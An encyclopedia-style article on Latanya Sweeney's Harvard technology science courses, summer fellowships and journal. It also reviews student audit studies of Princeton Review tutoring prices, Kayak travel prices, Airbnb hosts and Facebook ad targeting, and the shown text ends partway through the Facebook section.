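# Latanya Sweeney's teaching and student research in technology science

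## The courses, the summer research and the people they trained

Latanya Sweeney is an American computer scientist who taught technology science at Harvard University until 2026. The field uses experiments and measurement to study how technology affects society, including unintended harms. Her students picked a widely used technology and looked for what Sweeney calls a clash, a conflict between what a technology does and what a society's laws or values require. They tested for it with a simple experiment, then published the result or took it to a regulator. After one junior mapped the locations of Facebook Messenger users, Facebook changed the app within days, as Walsh recounts in *Preparing the Next Steps and the Next Generation*, an undated profile for Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science (IQSS). A summer fellowship, an online journal named *Technology Science* and an optional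 track in Harvard's Government Department called the Tech Science program grew around the courses.

Sweeney started a computer science degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) but left to found a company. In a remark quoted in Wikipedia's *Latanya Sweeney*, she said she was paid in business for work she thought noteworthy but had nowhere to publish it, so she went back to school. She earned her bachelor's degree through Harvard's Extension School and in 2001 became the first Black woman to earn a doctorate in computer science at MIT. She taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 1998 to 2011, according to her *Long Bio*. She founded the Data Privacy Lab, a research group, there in 2001 and brought it with her when she joined Harvard full time in 2011. The lab was based at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science (IQSS). It began with privacy and later studied discrimination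 by algorithms. In 2021 she launched a larger lab, the Public Interest Tech Lab, at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy, and described it to Walsh as "a bigger vision of the same thing."

### Two experiments to copy

The students modeled their work on two of Sweeney's own experiments. She did the first as a graduate student, in 1997 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Latanya Sweeney and Andrea Matwyshyn to Join FTC*. The Group Insurance Commission, a Massachusetts state agency, had shared state employees' health records with researchers and companies and maintained that the data were anonymous. The records had no names but included some basic biographical details. Public voter rolls listed the same kind of details with names. Sweeney compared the two files and identified the record of William Weld, the governor. The method works whenever a combination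 of ordinary facts fits only one person on the roll. She told Walsh that the experiment was simple but "had shown that our best practice wasn't enough". Walsh credits it with changes to the privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal law on medical records.

Sweeney's identification of one governor was a demonstration study. It established that the harm can happen, but not how many other employees she could have named. Her second model was an audit study, in which the researcher queries a working system many times, varies the input and records how the output changes. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney searched for people's names online and noted the ads that appeared beside the results. Ads hinting that the person had an arrest record came up more often for first names typically chosen by Black parents than for those typically chosen by white parents. This difference in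 rates on a live service does not by itself show whether the advertiser, the ad system or the public's clicking habits caused it. Sweeney says in her *Long Bio* that this work ignited the research area of algorithmic fairness. Neither experiment needed inside access to a company or an agency, so a student could attempt something similar.

### The courses and the Tech Science program

Sweeney began teaching in the Government Department in 2012. An early course was "Privacy and Technology", which Jinyan Zang took as a Harvard senior in 2012–13. Sweeney later taught "Data Science to Save the World", or Gov 2430, a number in Harvard's graduate range. According to the Data Privacy Lab's course page, the class met on Thursdays from two to four for a combined lecture and lab, followed by two hours of office hours. Students had no textbook to buy and worked on cases with real data, such as tweets,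 online ads and images.

In the spring of 2015 Sweeney taught Gov 2430 alongside Gov 1430, then titled "The Politics of Personal Data". At the end of the term she took 26 students from the two courses to Washington to present their work to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The session ran almost an hour over, as IQSS reported in *Data Science Students Visit FTC with Latanya Sweeney* (2015). By the fall of 2018, when Epstein and Sharfstein wrote *Amid Decline in Popularity, Harvard Government Department Turns to New Data* for the student newspaper, the undergraduate course, Gov 1430, had taken over Gov 2430's title, "Data Science to Save the World". By 2023 Gov 1430 was called "Tech Science to Save the World".

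Walsh writes that the department created the Tech Science program in 2015 at Sweeney's urging, while the *Long Bio* gives 2018. The later date is right for the track itself. That year, The Harvard Crimson reported that Government concentrators (majors) could specialize in Tech Science or Data Science for the first time, and the director of undergraduate studies called both tracks "experimental". In August 2015, a group of 47 researchers, professors and legal experts from 30 universities launched the journal, according to WIA Report's *Harvard Scholar Leads New Technology Journal* (2015). IQSS, describing the Washington trip two months earlier, mentioned two courses but no program. Walsh's date therefore probably marks when Sweeney and her collaborators started working under the Tech Science name.

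The department had its own reasons for wanting the track. According to Epstein and Sharfstein, the number of government concentrators fell from 477 in 2008 to fewer than 350 in 2017, while the number in computer science rose from 86 to 394. The department modeled the track on the studies of one student, Priscilla Guo, which Sweeney called a "prototype." Guo had graduated in 2018 with a curriculum she designed herself in technology, policy and society. She had taken courses from five departments and written a thesis, with Sweeney as adviser, on bias in the machine-learning algorithms that courts and police use.

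Under the department's 2023 rules a student in the program took six courses for it: three in the foundations of technology science, two in allied skills and one on technology and governance. They came on top of the sophomore tutorial, a seminar and four courses in the subfields of political science that every Government concentrator took, which makes twelve. On the form that students submitted, the Harvard Department of Government's *Plan of Study Supplement for Tech Science*, staff had already typed in the three foundations courses:

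- Gov 1430, "Tech Science to Save the World"
- Gov 1433, "Tech Science: From Democracy to Technocracy and Back Again"
- Gov 93b, "Technology Science Practicum", open only to students who had taken Gov 1430

In the practicum, which was new in 2018, students researched one conflict between technology and society and tried to solve it. Under the original plan, this work replaced a senior thesis. The department had five optional programs by the time it revised its general plan of study (Harvard Department of Government, 2023), and a concentrator could join only one. Under the 2018 rules, students who finished Tech Science received a certificate signed by the chair, but the program did not appear on their transcripts.

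Walsh describes a year of theory in the fall and experiments in the spring, followed by a smaller seminar the next fall for students who wanted to take their projects further. She gives no course numbers, but the description fits Gov 1433, Gov 1430 and Gov 93b, in that order. Three of the program's six courses were fixed, and all three were in Sweeney's field, so the track depended heavily on one professor.

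### The summer research

The summer research began at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where Sweeney, on leave from Harvard, became chief technologist in January 2014. In April she announced a fellowship there in an email that danah boyd (2014) forwarded to a sociology mailing list as *FTC Summer Research Fellowship Program*. Fellows would work full time for ten weeks from June 16 and pay for their own housing out of their salary. Applicants had to be US citizens who had completed at least two years of college, and community college students could apply. According to the job notice, copied by Cybertelecom (2014), fellows would design an experiment, collect the data, write a report and present it. The FTC's website, in *Blog Posts Tagged with Fellowships*, headed the announcement "Save the world", echoing the Harvard course. Sweeney explained her motive on her home page, *Latanya Sweeney,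 Ph.D*, writing that at the FTC she had often thought of her past students, who came mostly from computer science or government and badly wanted to change the world.

It is unclear how many fellows came, and Zang is the only one whose name is certain. He had graduated the year before. The FTC scheduled him and Sweeney for fifteen minutes at a workshop on big data to present their analysis. That October Sweeney spoke at another FTC workshop with a summer fellow whose name appears on a later slide as "Jinyin Yang", very likely a misspelling of Zang. The two had compared the home pages of the *Miami Herald* and its Spanish-language sister paper, *El Nuevo Herald*, which shared an owner and an advertising network. According to the FTC slide, 97% of 60 ads on the first site were in English and 63% of 51 ads on the second were in Spanish. The English site also had more generic shopping ads. The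 comparison, headed "quick peek" on the slide, was hardly more than a first look because it covered so few ads from only two pages.

A more substantial study from the same weeks, *Who Knows What About Me* (Zang, Dummit and colleagues, 2015), examined what mobile apps send to outside companies. Zang, Sweeney and their colleagues chose 110 of the most popular free apps of June and July 2014, from categories likely to handle sensitive matters such as health, jobs and location. They used each app while a proxy, a computer between the phone and the internet, recorded the traffic, then searched the recordings for personal details, search terms and coordinates. Given the dates, the study likely grew out of the fellowship, although the status of Zang's student co-authors that summer is uncertain.

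After Sweeney returned to Harvard, the summer work continued at the Data Privacy Lab. In the summer of 2016, a few undergraduates from other colleges, including Bucknell and Vassar, joined her to look for weaknesses in voter registration websites. In *Latanya Sweeney*, a biographical note for Wellesley College, she later counted this research, which she did with Zang and Ji Su Yoo, among her main achievements.

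From 2018 there was a formal fellowship with public calls for applicants. Technology Science's *Summer Research Fellowship 2018* offered ten weeks on the Harvard campus, a $5,000 stipend, free housing and up to $500 for travel. Students without research experience could apply, as long as they did not need a visa. Projects that year included software to move data from wearable devices into private stores under the user's control, and attempts to re-identify people in supposedly anonymous health data, as in the Weld experiment but with newer files. *Summer Research Fellowship 2019* offered the same terms, and one task was to build a searchable library of more than two million online political ads. *Summer Research Fellowship 2020* offered a $5,250 stipend but no housing, and fellows could work on contact tracing over a campus Wi-Fi network or on a service to alert voters to unexpected changes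 in their registration. In 2021 the program was fully remote, and fellows could work half time for ten weeks for $3,500 or 40 hours over two weeks for $600. *Summer Research Fellowship 2021* presents the program as a joint effort with the new Public Interest Tech Lab. Later calls, if there were any, do not seem to have survived.

These calls are weak evidence of what the summers produced, because they name no fellows and give no numbers. In all four years the organizers listed the same successes, including changes to Facebook's data collection and the discovery of a "Tiger Mom Tax" in a tutoring company's prices. They credited these to "fellows and students" together, so it is unclear which came from the summers and which from the courses. Some projects lasted. The 2018 wearables work was part of MyDataCan, which the Public Interest Tech Lab later housed, and the 2020 voter alert looks like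 the start of VoteFlare, another of the lab's projects.

### Who enrolled, and what became of them

Harvard does not seem to have published enrollment figures for any of the courses. The nearest thing to a count is the 26 students from two classes who went to Washington in 2015. By 2018 Sweeney had taken "dozens" of students to the FTC, according to Epstein and Sharfstein. Leonie Barker Beyrle, the program's research manager from 2022, told Walsh that undergraduates came from the arts and humanities as well as from government and computer science. The Kennedy School classes mixed people from government and the technology industry with students from Harvard's schools of education and design, from MIT and from Tufts.

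A year after "Privacy and Technology", Zang was at the FTC with Sweeney. He returned to Harvard with her, helped set up Tech Science while working on a doctorate in government, and was the contact for applicants to the summer fellowship in 2018 and 2020. In 2021, the year he finished the doctorate, he published a study in which he found that Facebook's advertising algorithms can discriminate by race and ethnicity. He then became chief operating officer of Axle, a data company for the trucking industry that he created with Dhruv Gupta, a 2020 Tech Science graduate. Sweeney's *Long Bio* describes the program as preparation for jobs as technologists in the public interest, and Zang told Walsh that Harvard should train leaders who serve more than "the interests of corporations, or technologists". The number of alumni who went into public interest work is unknown. Zang and Gupta appear in an article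 about gifts to the program, the kind that features its most successful graduates, so their careers cannot be taken as typical.

### The position since 2026

Sweeney still held the Daniel Paul professorship in 2025, when *Time* put her on its list of influential people in artificial intelligence, as the Harvard Gazette reported in *Latanya Sweeney on Time magazine's list of 100 Most Influential People*. That September, she and her spouse, Sylvia Barrett, told residents of Currier House, the undergraduate residence they had led since 2016, that this would be their last year there. Church and Srivastava explained in *Currier House Faculty Deans To Step Down at End of Academic Year* that faculty deans can serve for at most ten years, and did not report that Sweeney was leaving her professorship. The new deans were due to take over on July 1, 2026, according to Shaw's *New Faculty Deans Announced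 for Currier House*.

The professorship ended too. The Shorenstein Center, a research center at the Kennedy School, describes her on its website as a former professor who held the chair "until 2026". It doesn't give the month, the reason or where she went. No announcement of a next post had surfaced by early December 2026. The center also uses the past tense for her roles as director of the two labs and editor of the journal. It is unclear whether the labs and journal have closed or other people now run them.

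Her courses had dropped off the schedule before that. The Harvard Department of Government's *Undergraduate Courses for Spring 2026* (2025), an October 2025 list that the department expected to update, includes no course under Sweeney's name and no Gov 1430, 1433 or 93b. The absence of 1430 matters most, because the experiments course was normally taught in spring and the other two probably ran in the fall. Four courses by other teachers still had the Tech Science label: data analysis and a seminar on artificial intelligence in the department, and philosophy of technology and cybersecurity at the Kennedy School. Students could still take courses that counted toward the program that spring, but none of the three that the 2023 form required as foundations.

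## How students are taught to find and test a harm

Sweeney designed her courses around the difference in speed between policy and technology. "Policy moves in a function of years," she said in a profile by the Harvard Kennedy School, while technology moves "in a function of months." By the time a legislature agrees on a rule, millions of people may be using the product and other companies may have copied it. In a talk at Dartmouth College, covered in The Dartmouth Review's *Latanya Sweeney on the Technocracy*, she gave the example of Sony's 1983 camcorder, which recorded sound but had no mute button. The omission led to several arrests for illegal wiretapping, and later cameras kept the same design. In a lecture at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US research funder, she said that the button would have cost less than a penny and that such small changes are much easier to make while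 engineers are still designing a product. The lecture dates from early 2022, judging by its announcement (Hunter, 2022, *NSF CISE Distinguished Lecture*).

Sweeney's method had six steps. Students spotted a clash, stated it as a conflict between two parties, chose the simplest experiment that would expose it, ran the experiment, published the result with its data and took it to people who could act. Sweeney described much of this in two Harvard Kennedy School interviews. In a 2021 podcast, she said that each year's class took five real-world problems, ran scientific experiments on them and used the results to push for action in the media, government and business. In an interview during the pandemic, she added the question of what kind of change would result if students exposed a consequence. She didn't mention the two-party wording or data sharing in either interview. Both come from the journal's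 published plans and rules, so it is an inference that every class practiced them.

### Choosing the problem and the experiment

Sweeney sometimes gave students the problems to study. She said in 2021 that she chose the five problems herself, and in the NSF lecture she recalled handing out a portfolio of about ten. By the time of that lecture, she was teaching students to identify promising problems and write them up as plans that other people could carry out. Her team still supplied topics to start from, according to *HARU Technology Studies to the Save the World*, a description of the project on a site for shared teaching materials.

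Each published plan opens by naming two parties, joined by the word "versus". For example, Max Weiss's plan on computer-generated comments to federal agencies, listed on the Technology Science website, is headed "American Society versus the U.S. Government". To name the second party, a student has to work out who controls the technology and would therefore have to change it.

Sweeney insisted on simple experiments partly because her own had worked. She said in the podcast that when she came back from the FTC, she realized she could teach students to do the same. In the 2013 syllabus for "Data Science to Save the World", on the Data Privacy Lab's website, she advised students to be comfortable with spreadsheets and simple programs but did not require programming, which let in people from other fields. She told the NSF audience that students from the history of science had done "some amazing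 work", and that with a hundred problems available, people could pick the ones that suited their discipline. A simple test probably also helps at the last step, because a journalist or regulator without technical training can follow it.

The students had to think about remedies too. Joan Donovan, then research director of the Shorenstein Center, sat in on several classes and said in the Kennedy School profile that students had to prototype designs as well as criticize them. Sweeney's own example came from her work at the FTC. A phone looking for Wi-Fi networks broadcasts an identifier, which a store with three receivers can use to locate a customer. Her staff looked for alternatives in the phone's design, such as having it keep changing the identifier, which Apple later did. In the Kennedy School course, she taught companies' side of the problem as "stakeholder design", in which a business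 promises society, much like a warranty, that its product will not cause a particular harm.

### From the lab assignment to Washington

Each year, the program taught theory in the fall, ran experiments in the spring and offered an optional seminar. The 2013 syllabus covered one term in six units, each with a lab assignment, so work was due about every other week. Students did most labs in groups, on tasks such as surveys, statistical analysis, image analysis and web searching. Labs counted for 30% of the grade and class participation for 20%. A final project made up the other half, and each student had to present it at a public fair with a poster and a written report.

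IQSS's *Professor Sweeney Student Project Fair* (2015) is the program for one of these fairs, held that May. Sixty-six students from Gov 1430 and Gov 2430 presented nearly 40 projects, on subjects including smart televisions, license plate readers, Uber's prices and their classmates' passwords. The 66 presenters are a better guide to the size of the two courses than the 26 students who traveled to Washington. The organizers marveled at what "2 weeks of student effort" could reveal. Students can query a website many times in two weeks, but that is hardly enough time to find out why the site behaves as it does.

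The study of the Princeton Review's tutoring prices, which became one of the program's best known, is not on the list. All four of its authors had other projects at the fair, so the study probably came from another part of the coursework.

Sweeney took students to the FTC because she had seen a need there. She told the NSF audience that the agency's investigators had no way to examine the technology itself, so she set up a lab inside the agency to run experiments for them. The chairwoman said she could use 100 such technologists, and Sweeney realized that nobody was training them. The Ford Foundation helped arrange the 2015 visit. Afterward IQSS wrote that regulators had "gained insights into unforeseen societal consequences of technology" but named no investigation or rule that followed. Regulators probably listened to the students, but the visit is weak evidence that the students changed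 anything at the agency.

Sweeney called this last stage "helping the helpers". The helpers seem to be people already able to act, such as journalists, advocacy groups and regulators. A student's job was to give them something to act on. In the Dartmouth talk, she stressed that drawing attention to a problem is the most important part, since the rest cannot happen without it.

### The Princeton Review plan

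By late 2019 the method had a written form called the investigation plan, a proposal for a study with a forecast of how people would respond to its result. The earliest of the three on the journal's list is Sweeney's *Revisiting Price Discrimination at the Princeton Review*, dated November 18, 2019. The Princeton Review sells preparation for the SAT, a US college admissions test. In 2015 the four students had found that its price for the same online tutoring depended on the customer's ZIP code, and the news organization ProPublica found that Asians were almost twice as likely to get a higher price. In her summary, Sweeney misstates ProPublica's finding as Asians paying almost twice as much, but she reports it correctly later in the plan.

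Sweeney begins with the conflict, "Society versus Princeton Review", and the issue, fair pricing. She then writes the desired outcome as a design goal: "Construct a technology for online tutoring pricing such that the prices are fair." Fair here meant one price for the same online service wherever the student lived. She explains that in-person tutoring is different because wages and rents vary from place to place.

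Nobody could simply repeat the 2015 study, because the website had changed. Customers used to type in a ZIP code to see the online price. By 2019 the site seemed to infer a visitor's location from the IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet, although a box asking for a ZIP code appeared once. Sweeney proposed three studies:

- **A geographical survey.** A computer program visits the site from IP addresses around the country and records the price of the same online service in each place.
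- **A sample survey.** A person does the same by hand for a smaller selection of places.
- **A study of guaranteed scores.** The researcher examines where the company offers in-person tutoring with a guaranteed SAT score, and compares the prices with local costs or with gaps in education. Researchers could also check whether the conditions of the guarantee are fair.

When she first looked at the site, two browsers on one computer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed different prices for the same service, while in another check the price was the same from Massachusetts and California. Something other than location may have affected the price. None of the three proposals includes a test of different browsers or repeated visits from one place, so a researcher could mistake a difference between browsers for a difference between regions.

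The forecast covers only the two surveys of online prices. If they showed unequal prices, Sweeney expected journalists to respond first. The company would answer that its costs differ around the country, which is true of in-person tutoring but irrelevant to an online service. It would also encourage flattering stories about students whose scores had improved. If the pattern resembled the one from 2015, Asian American advocacy groups might issue a letter of concern. The FTC might investigate, probably in private. Sweeney thought that pressure from all three would make the company change its prices, though the press and advocates would probably be enough. She expected no change without press coverage, and thought that coverage alone might fail if the company managed to confuse the issue.

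The 2015 finding does not fit this forecast well, because it had press coverage and a racial disparity but still led to little. Sweeney says a lawsuit overshadowed it. Asian advocacy groups were suing Harvard over admissions, and the students who had studied the prices were at Harvard. The case had nothing to do with tutoring, but she thought the association had limited the response, and that a 2019 verdict made it a good time to try again. Her explanation is plausible, but she offers no evidence for it, such as an advocacy group that stayed away for that reason.

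She also suggests that equal prices would show that the earlier studies eventually had an impact. That doesn't follow, because the company had changed how its website handled prices and could have dropped the regional differences for unrelated reasons.

It is unclear whether anyone ran the study. The journal's list shows the plan with no result attached.

### The journal and its editor

*Technology Science* accepted original work on the benefits or harms of technology for people, organizations, politics and society, and particularly welcomed studies of a clash. Its founders also wanted to publish quickly, arguing in the journal's *About Us* that research is slow and that print delays can make a finding appear too late to influence a decision. Under its *Editorial Policy*, a paper appears about seven days after final editing, free to read, without waiting for an issue to fill. One poster at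 the May 2015 fair was about price discrimination in international travel. By August the new journal had a paper on that subject, according to *Professor Latanya Sweeney Launches New Privacy and Technology Journal*, a notice from EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that had Sweeney on its advisory board. If the paper grew out of the poster, as seems likely, it took about three months.

Authors could submit a paper only through a member of the editorial board, who had to invite it, approve it and send it in. One member's approval was enough, except for a smaller set of papers, the *Journal of Technology Science*, which needed approval from three. Board members were established researchers or teachers of courses in the field. The editors said they wanted teachers because early findings often appear first in term papers.

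Sweeney taught the students, headed the journal and directed the lab that published it. The policy gives the editors "sole editorial control" and has no rule on recusal, so it allows a teacher to approve a student's paper. The board offered some protection because most of its more than 50 members worked outside Harvard, including Helen Nissenbaum of New York University and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, although Sweeney's former student Zang was also a member. A separate advisory board, which included former FTC chair Edith Ramirez, received reports on the journal but did not review papers. Still, when the only required reviewer is the person who invited the paper, approval is closer to sponsorship than to independent review.

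The rule on data is a stronger safeguard. Authors had to deposit their data and analysis in Harvard Dataverse, an online research archive, and the editors rarely granted exemptions, so anyone who doubted a student's numbers could recalculate them. The deposit for the tutoring study is dated September 1, 2015, the day ProPublica published its own story. However, an archive doesn't help anyone collect the data again, and a live website may no longer work the way it did, as Sweeney found in 2019.

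### Learning and adoption elsewhere

Neither Sweeney in her interviews nor Walsh in her profile of the program reports any evaluation of what students learned, such as a test before and after a course or a comparison with similar students who did not take it. They point instead to studies that led to new laws or changes in business practice. Those successes show what some students could do but are weak evidence about the typical student. Self-selection would also complicate any evaluation. Sweeney told the NSF audience that students now chose her classes because they felt "an obligation and a calling", so many of them may have arrived already determined to do this kind of work.

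Most of the evidence on adoption concerns what Harvard offered. Sweeney said in the NSF lecture that her team had about 100 study plans, formerly called investigation plans, and was offering them to teachers and schools around the country. The project had a grant from the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of universities that train students for this kind of work. The project's organizers wanted enough schools to join to produce 100 research papers. The network had about 60 members, but Sweeney acknowledged that there might be "60 visions" of what to teach, so membership does not mean that a school used her method. Nor does having members in the research network sponsored by the Public Interest Tech Lab, which draws them from 50 schools.

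Later the Hopewell Fund, a US charity, gave money to develop the curriculum and share students' research proposals beyond Harvard. Barker Beyrle, the research manager, told Walsh that the team had "more ideas than we have hours in the day to carry out". Walsh does not say how much the fund gave or name a university that had taken up a proposal.

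## Studies that measure prices and treatment on working platforms

An audit study works best when the researcher's requests differ in only one detail, such as the customer's location. If the answer changes with that detail but stays the same when a request is repeated, the detail affects the answer. The researcher also learns how large the difference is and which inputs produce it. The researcher cannot learn from an audit why the company built the system that way, or how many customers lose out unless the number of people who send each input is known. Because a company can change its site at any time, the result holds only for the dates of the test.

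### One online course, three prices

The Princeton Review study began when Christian Haigh, a Harvard undergraduate taking "Data Science to Save the World", was looking for hotel prices that changed with the customer's location. He wasn't finding much, he told ProPublica, and turned to websites that required a ZIP code, suspecting that they might use it to set prices. One was The Princeton Review, which asked for a ZIP code before it showed a price for online SAT tutoring.

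Vafa, Haigh and colleagues (2015), in *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, noticed that the web address of the price page ended with the ZIP code, so anyone could change it and see the price somewhere else. In March 2015 the students wrote a program that did this for packages picked at random, and found that prices varied. On August 8 and 9 a second program requested the page once for each of the 32,989 ZIP codes on a list from the 2010 census, always for the cheapest package of 24 hours with a human tutor online.

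| Package price | Price per hour | ZIP codes | Share of ZIP codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,760 | $115 | 24,492 | 74.2% |
| $3,000 | $125 | 5,971 | 18.1% |
| $3,240 | $135 | 2,526 | 7.66% |

The highest price was $480, or 17%, above the lowest. Every ZIP code in Maine, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Vermont had the highest price, and every ZIP code in 31 other states had the lowest.

The mean of $2,840.19 is an average over ZIP codes rather than customers, so a rural ZIP code with a few hundred residents counts as much as a city one with tens of thousands. Similarly, 7.66% is the share of ZIP codes with the top price. The share of customers who saw that price was probably higher, because the expensive areas included New York City and other crowded parts of the Northeast. The students had no data on who bought the package.

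Economists distinguish three kinds of price discrimination. In first-degree discrimination, the seller charges each buyer a personal price, ideally the most that buyer would pay. Second-degree prices depend on quantity, as with bulk discounts, and third-degree prices depend on the buyer's group, as with student discounts. Vafa and colleagues classed the tutoring prices as third-degree, with regions as the groups. A seller can maintain such prices only if buyers cannot switch groups, and the students pointed out that a customer in an expensive area might type in a cheaper ZIP code.

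They argued that an online service should cost the same everywhere because it draws on the same tutors. They wrote, "We do not know why these prices differ, only that they do," but raised weaker competition in some areas as a possible reason. They left any link with income or race for later researchers to study, although ProPublica's article credits them with finding higher prices in higher-income areas.

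### How a regional price can fall unequally by race

ProPublica's reporters examined race and income. They improved code that one of the students had posted online and collected prices for all three tutoring packages in July and August 2015. Their prices for the package the students had studied matched the students' figures, a useful independent check. They based their demographic analysis on the most expensive package, Premier, which had four prices between $6,600 and $8,400.

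In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin matched these prices to census data. They used 26,892 census areas that approximate ZIP codes and left out 6,252 with missing data or large sampling errors. Asians were 1.8 times as likely as non-Asians to live in an area with one of the higher prices. They made up 4.9% of the US population but more than 8% of the residents of those areas.

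This ratio describes the chance of seeing a higher price, not the price itself. The highest Premier price was only 27% above the lowest, so the claim in the summary of Sweeney's 2019 plan that Asians paid almost twice as much cannot be correct.

A company can produce such a gap without knowing anyone's race. Suppose it charges more in one city, where 30% of a country's Asian residents and 15% of its other residents live. Everyone in the city sees the same price, but across the country Asian residents are twice as likely as other residents to see the higher one. The Princeton Review charged its top Premier price throughout the New York City area and $7,200, one step above the lowest price, in much of California. Both places have large Asian populations.

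Income alone cannot account for the gap, although the company also tended to charge more in rich areas. Larson and colleagues split the areas at the national median household income, $53,046, and found that Asians were 2.2 times as likely as non-Asians to face a higher price in the poorer areas and 1.4 times as likely in the richer ones. One ZIP code in Flushing, Queens, was 70.5% Asian and had a median income of $41,884, yet it had the highest price, while wealthy neighborhoods in Dallas had the lowest. The results also held when the reporters left out New York City. They did not adjust for local wages or competition, which the company gave as its explanation.

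The Princeton Review told ProPublica that its prices reflected regional costs and competition, and that the areas with higher prices also had more journalists, financial workers and Democratic voters. Business Insider's *The Princeton Review's pricing method has a terrible impact on Asians* reproduces the full statement, in which the company said that it did not use an algorithm and that calling the practice discrimination misused the word. A spokesperson added that 95% of its tutoring was in person and that it also matched online students with local tutors in case they wanted to meet. If that is right, the students were wrong to assume a single group of tutors, and the cost of online lessons could vary by region.

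The company said its price zones were entire cities, regions or states, but the students found two prices within Binghamton, New York.

Even if the pricing affected racial groups unequally, it was probably legal. Andrew Selbst, an attorney who had written about bias in big data, told ProPublica that charging different prices in different places is generally lawful if the seller doesn't intend to discriminate by race. US law also forbids some unintentional discrimination, but mainly in fields such as housing and employment.

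It is unclear whether the company later changed its policy. The Princeton Review's undated *Pricing FAQs* page lists four regional prices for tutoring, online or in person, and puts "about 75% of the country" at the base price. That is close to the students' figure of 74.2% of ZIP codes, so the company may also be counting places rather than people. Nobody seems to have repeated the full survey.

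### Travel prices by apparent country

A website can estimate a customer's location from their IP address, so location can also affect a price when the customer never enters it. *Who's Paying More to Tour These United States?*, by Rose and Rahman, tested whether foreign tourists see higher prices for American hotels and rental cars. The study came out of Rose's work in Gov 1430. To appear to the travel site Kayak as customers in other places, the two students connected through virtual private networks, which relay a user's traffic through a server elsewhere.

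The researchers posed as customers in 29 foreign countries and three US cities. In each place they looked up prices for 12 hotels in Los Angeles, 12 in Chicago, and compact cars from three rental agencies in both cities, which gave about 960 prices in total. To rule out other causes of price differences, they collected all the prices on April 27, 2015, for the same night in June, cleared the browser's cookies each time they changed location, and converted all currencies at that day's rates.

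Customers in Boston, New York and Washington saw the same prices. Kayak sent visitors from 11 of the foreign countries to its US site, where they saw US prices. Visitors from most of the other countries saw higher prices. Visitors from eight countries saw average prices more than 5% above the US level for Los Angeles hotels, and visitors from 11 countries did for Chicago hotels. For Taiwan the gap was 18.5% in Los Angeles and 21.2% in Chicago, while Canadians paid 2.5% less than Americans for Chicago hotels. Car rental prices varied much more. The students left one result off their chart because it was so extreme, a 148% markup for Canadians renting in Los Angeles.

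Rose and Rahman called this price discrimination, but their evidence for that is weaker than the tutoring study's. Kayak gathers offers from many booking sites and may show different ones in each country. A higher average could therefore come from a different set of sellers rather than one seller charging foreigners more. The students acknowledged this and said they had not tried to complete a booking from abroad. They also left out taxes and fees. They established only that Kayak displayed different prices to customers who seemed to be in different countries.

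The paper includes no response from Kayak. A later audit, *Your Browsing History May Cost You*, also tested flights and hotels on Kayak but used nine artificial customer profiles to vary browsing behavior instead of country. Some profiles were nearly 90% more likely than the best-performing one to see a worse price for a flight, and nearly 60% more likely for a hotel. This makes it more plausible that some sellers on the site adjust prices to the customer, but it does not confirm the differences between countries.

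### Asian American hosts on Airbnb

Race is harder to audit than location because a researcher cannot change an Airbnb host's race and keep the home the same without posting fake listings. In *The Model Minority?*, Gilheany, Wang and Xi therefore compared real listings. They followed up a Harvard Business School study that had found that Black hosts in New York earned 12% less than other hosts.

On April 23, 2015, the three students collected listings from the area where Oakland meets Berkeley in California. They judged each host's race from the profile photo and dropped unclear cases, which left 75 white and 26 Asian hosts. The white hosts' homes were larger, averaging 1.68 bedrooms against 1.27 for the Asian hosts, so comparing prices directly would have been misleading. The students instead used a statistical method called regression, which estimates how the price changes with one feature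 when the others stay the same. Their final model included the number of bedrooms, the number of guests and the host's race.

The coefficient for an Asian host was −0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.04). The model appears to use the logarithm of the price. If so, Asian hosts' prices were about 18% lower, with an interval from roughly 3.5% to 31% lower. The students estimated the difference at about $90 a week for a one-bedroom rental for one guest.

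The students wrote that Asian hosts "earn" less, and GBH (2015), a Boston public broadcaster, repeated this. But the data included only asking prices, not bookings. Asian hosts may have charged less because guests avoided them at higher prices, or because they wanted to fill more nights. The students mention both possibilities and do not choose between them.

Omitted variables are another problem. If something affects the price, differs between the two groups and is missing from the model, the estimated effect of race will include its effect. Neighborhood is the most obvious candidate. Asian hosts who lived on cheaper streets would have charged less even if no guest cared about race. The students said they could not include ZIP codes because they are categories rather than quantities, but regressions routinely include categories by using a yes-or-no variable for each one. The model also left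 out guest reviews and the host's age and gender. With only 26 Asian hosts, a few unusual homes could have shifted the result.

Larger studies support the direction of the finding, though probably not its size. In a master's thesis, Fairley (2021) found that Asian or Hispanic hosts had fewer bookings and charged about 4% less per night on average. The 4% difference is barely inside the students' interval. Zeng (2024), in *Navigating Racial Bias in the Sharing Economy*, examined all US Airbnb listings from May 2015 to April 2023 and found weaker demand for Black, Hispanic and Asian hosts than for white hosts with similar offerings. According to *The Evolution of Discrimination in Online Markets*, discrimination against Asian hosts increased during the pandemic.

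The students backed the business school researchers' proposal that Airbnb limit who can see profile pictures. Their paper has no reply from the company.

### Race in Facebook's advertising tools

*How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* describes how Jinyan Zang audited Facebook in January 2020 and January 2021. Facebook does not ask its users for their race, but it lets advertisers upload lists of people. Zang therefore used North Carolina's public voter list, on which people state their own race.

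He tested two tools, Lookalike Audiences and Special Ad Audiences, that find new people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Facebook introduced Special Ad Audiences in 2019 for housing, job and credit ads after settling lawsuits with civil rights groups. The tool was supposed to find similar people without considering age, gender or ZIP code.

Zang first set aside a million Black voters and a million white voters. He then drew 10,000 Black voters from the rest, uploaded them as if they were customers, and had Facebook build a Lookalike audience from the 1% of US users most similar to them. Facebook would not show him that audience's racial makeup, but its planning tool estimated how many people an ad could reach in a day and let him exclude one audience from another.

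In 2021 the million Black voters had an estimated daily reach of 299,000. When Zang excluded the Lookalike audience, the estimate fell to 160,000, so 139,000 of the people reached were also in the Lookalike audience. The same subtraction for the white voters gave an overlap of 17,000. Black voters therefore made up 89% of the combined overlap. If the tool had selected equally from both lists, they would have made up 50%.

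| Uploaded list and tool | Share of the same race, 2020 | Share of the same race, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters, Lookalike | 83% | 89% |
| Black voters, Special Ad | 83% | 76% |
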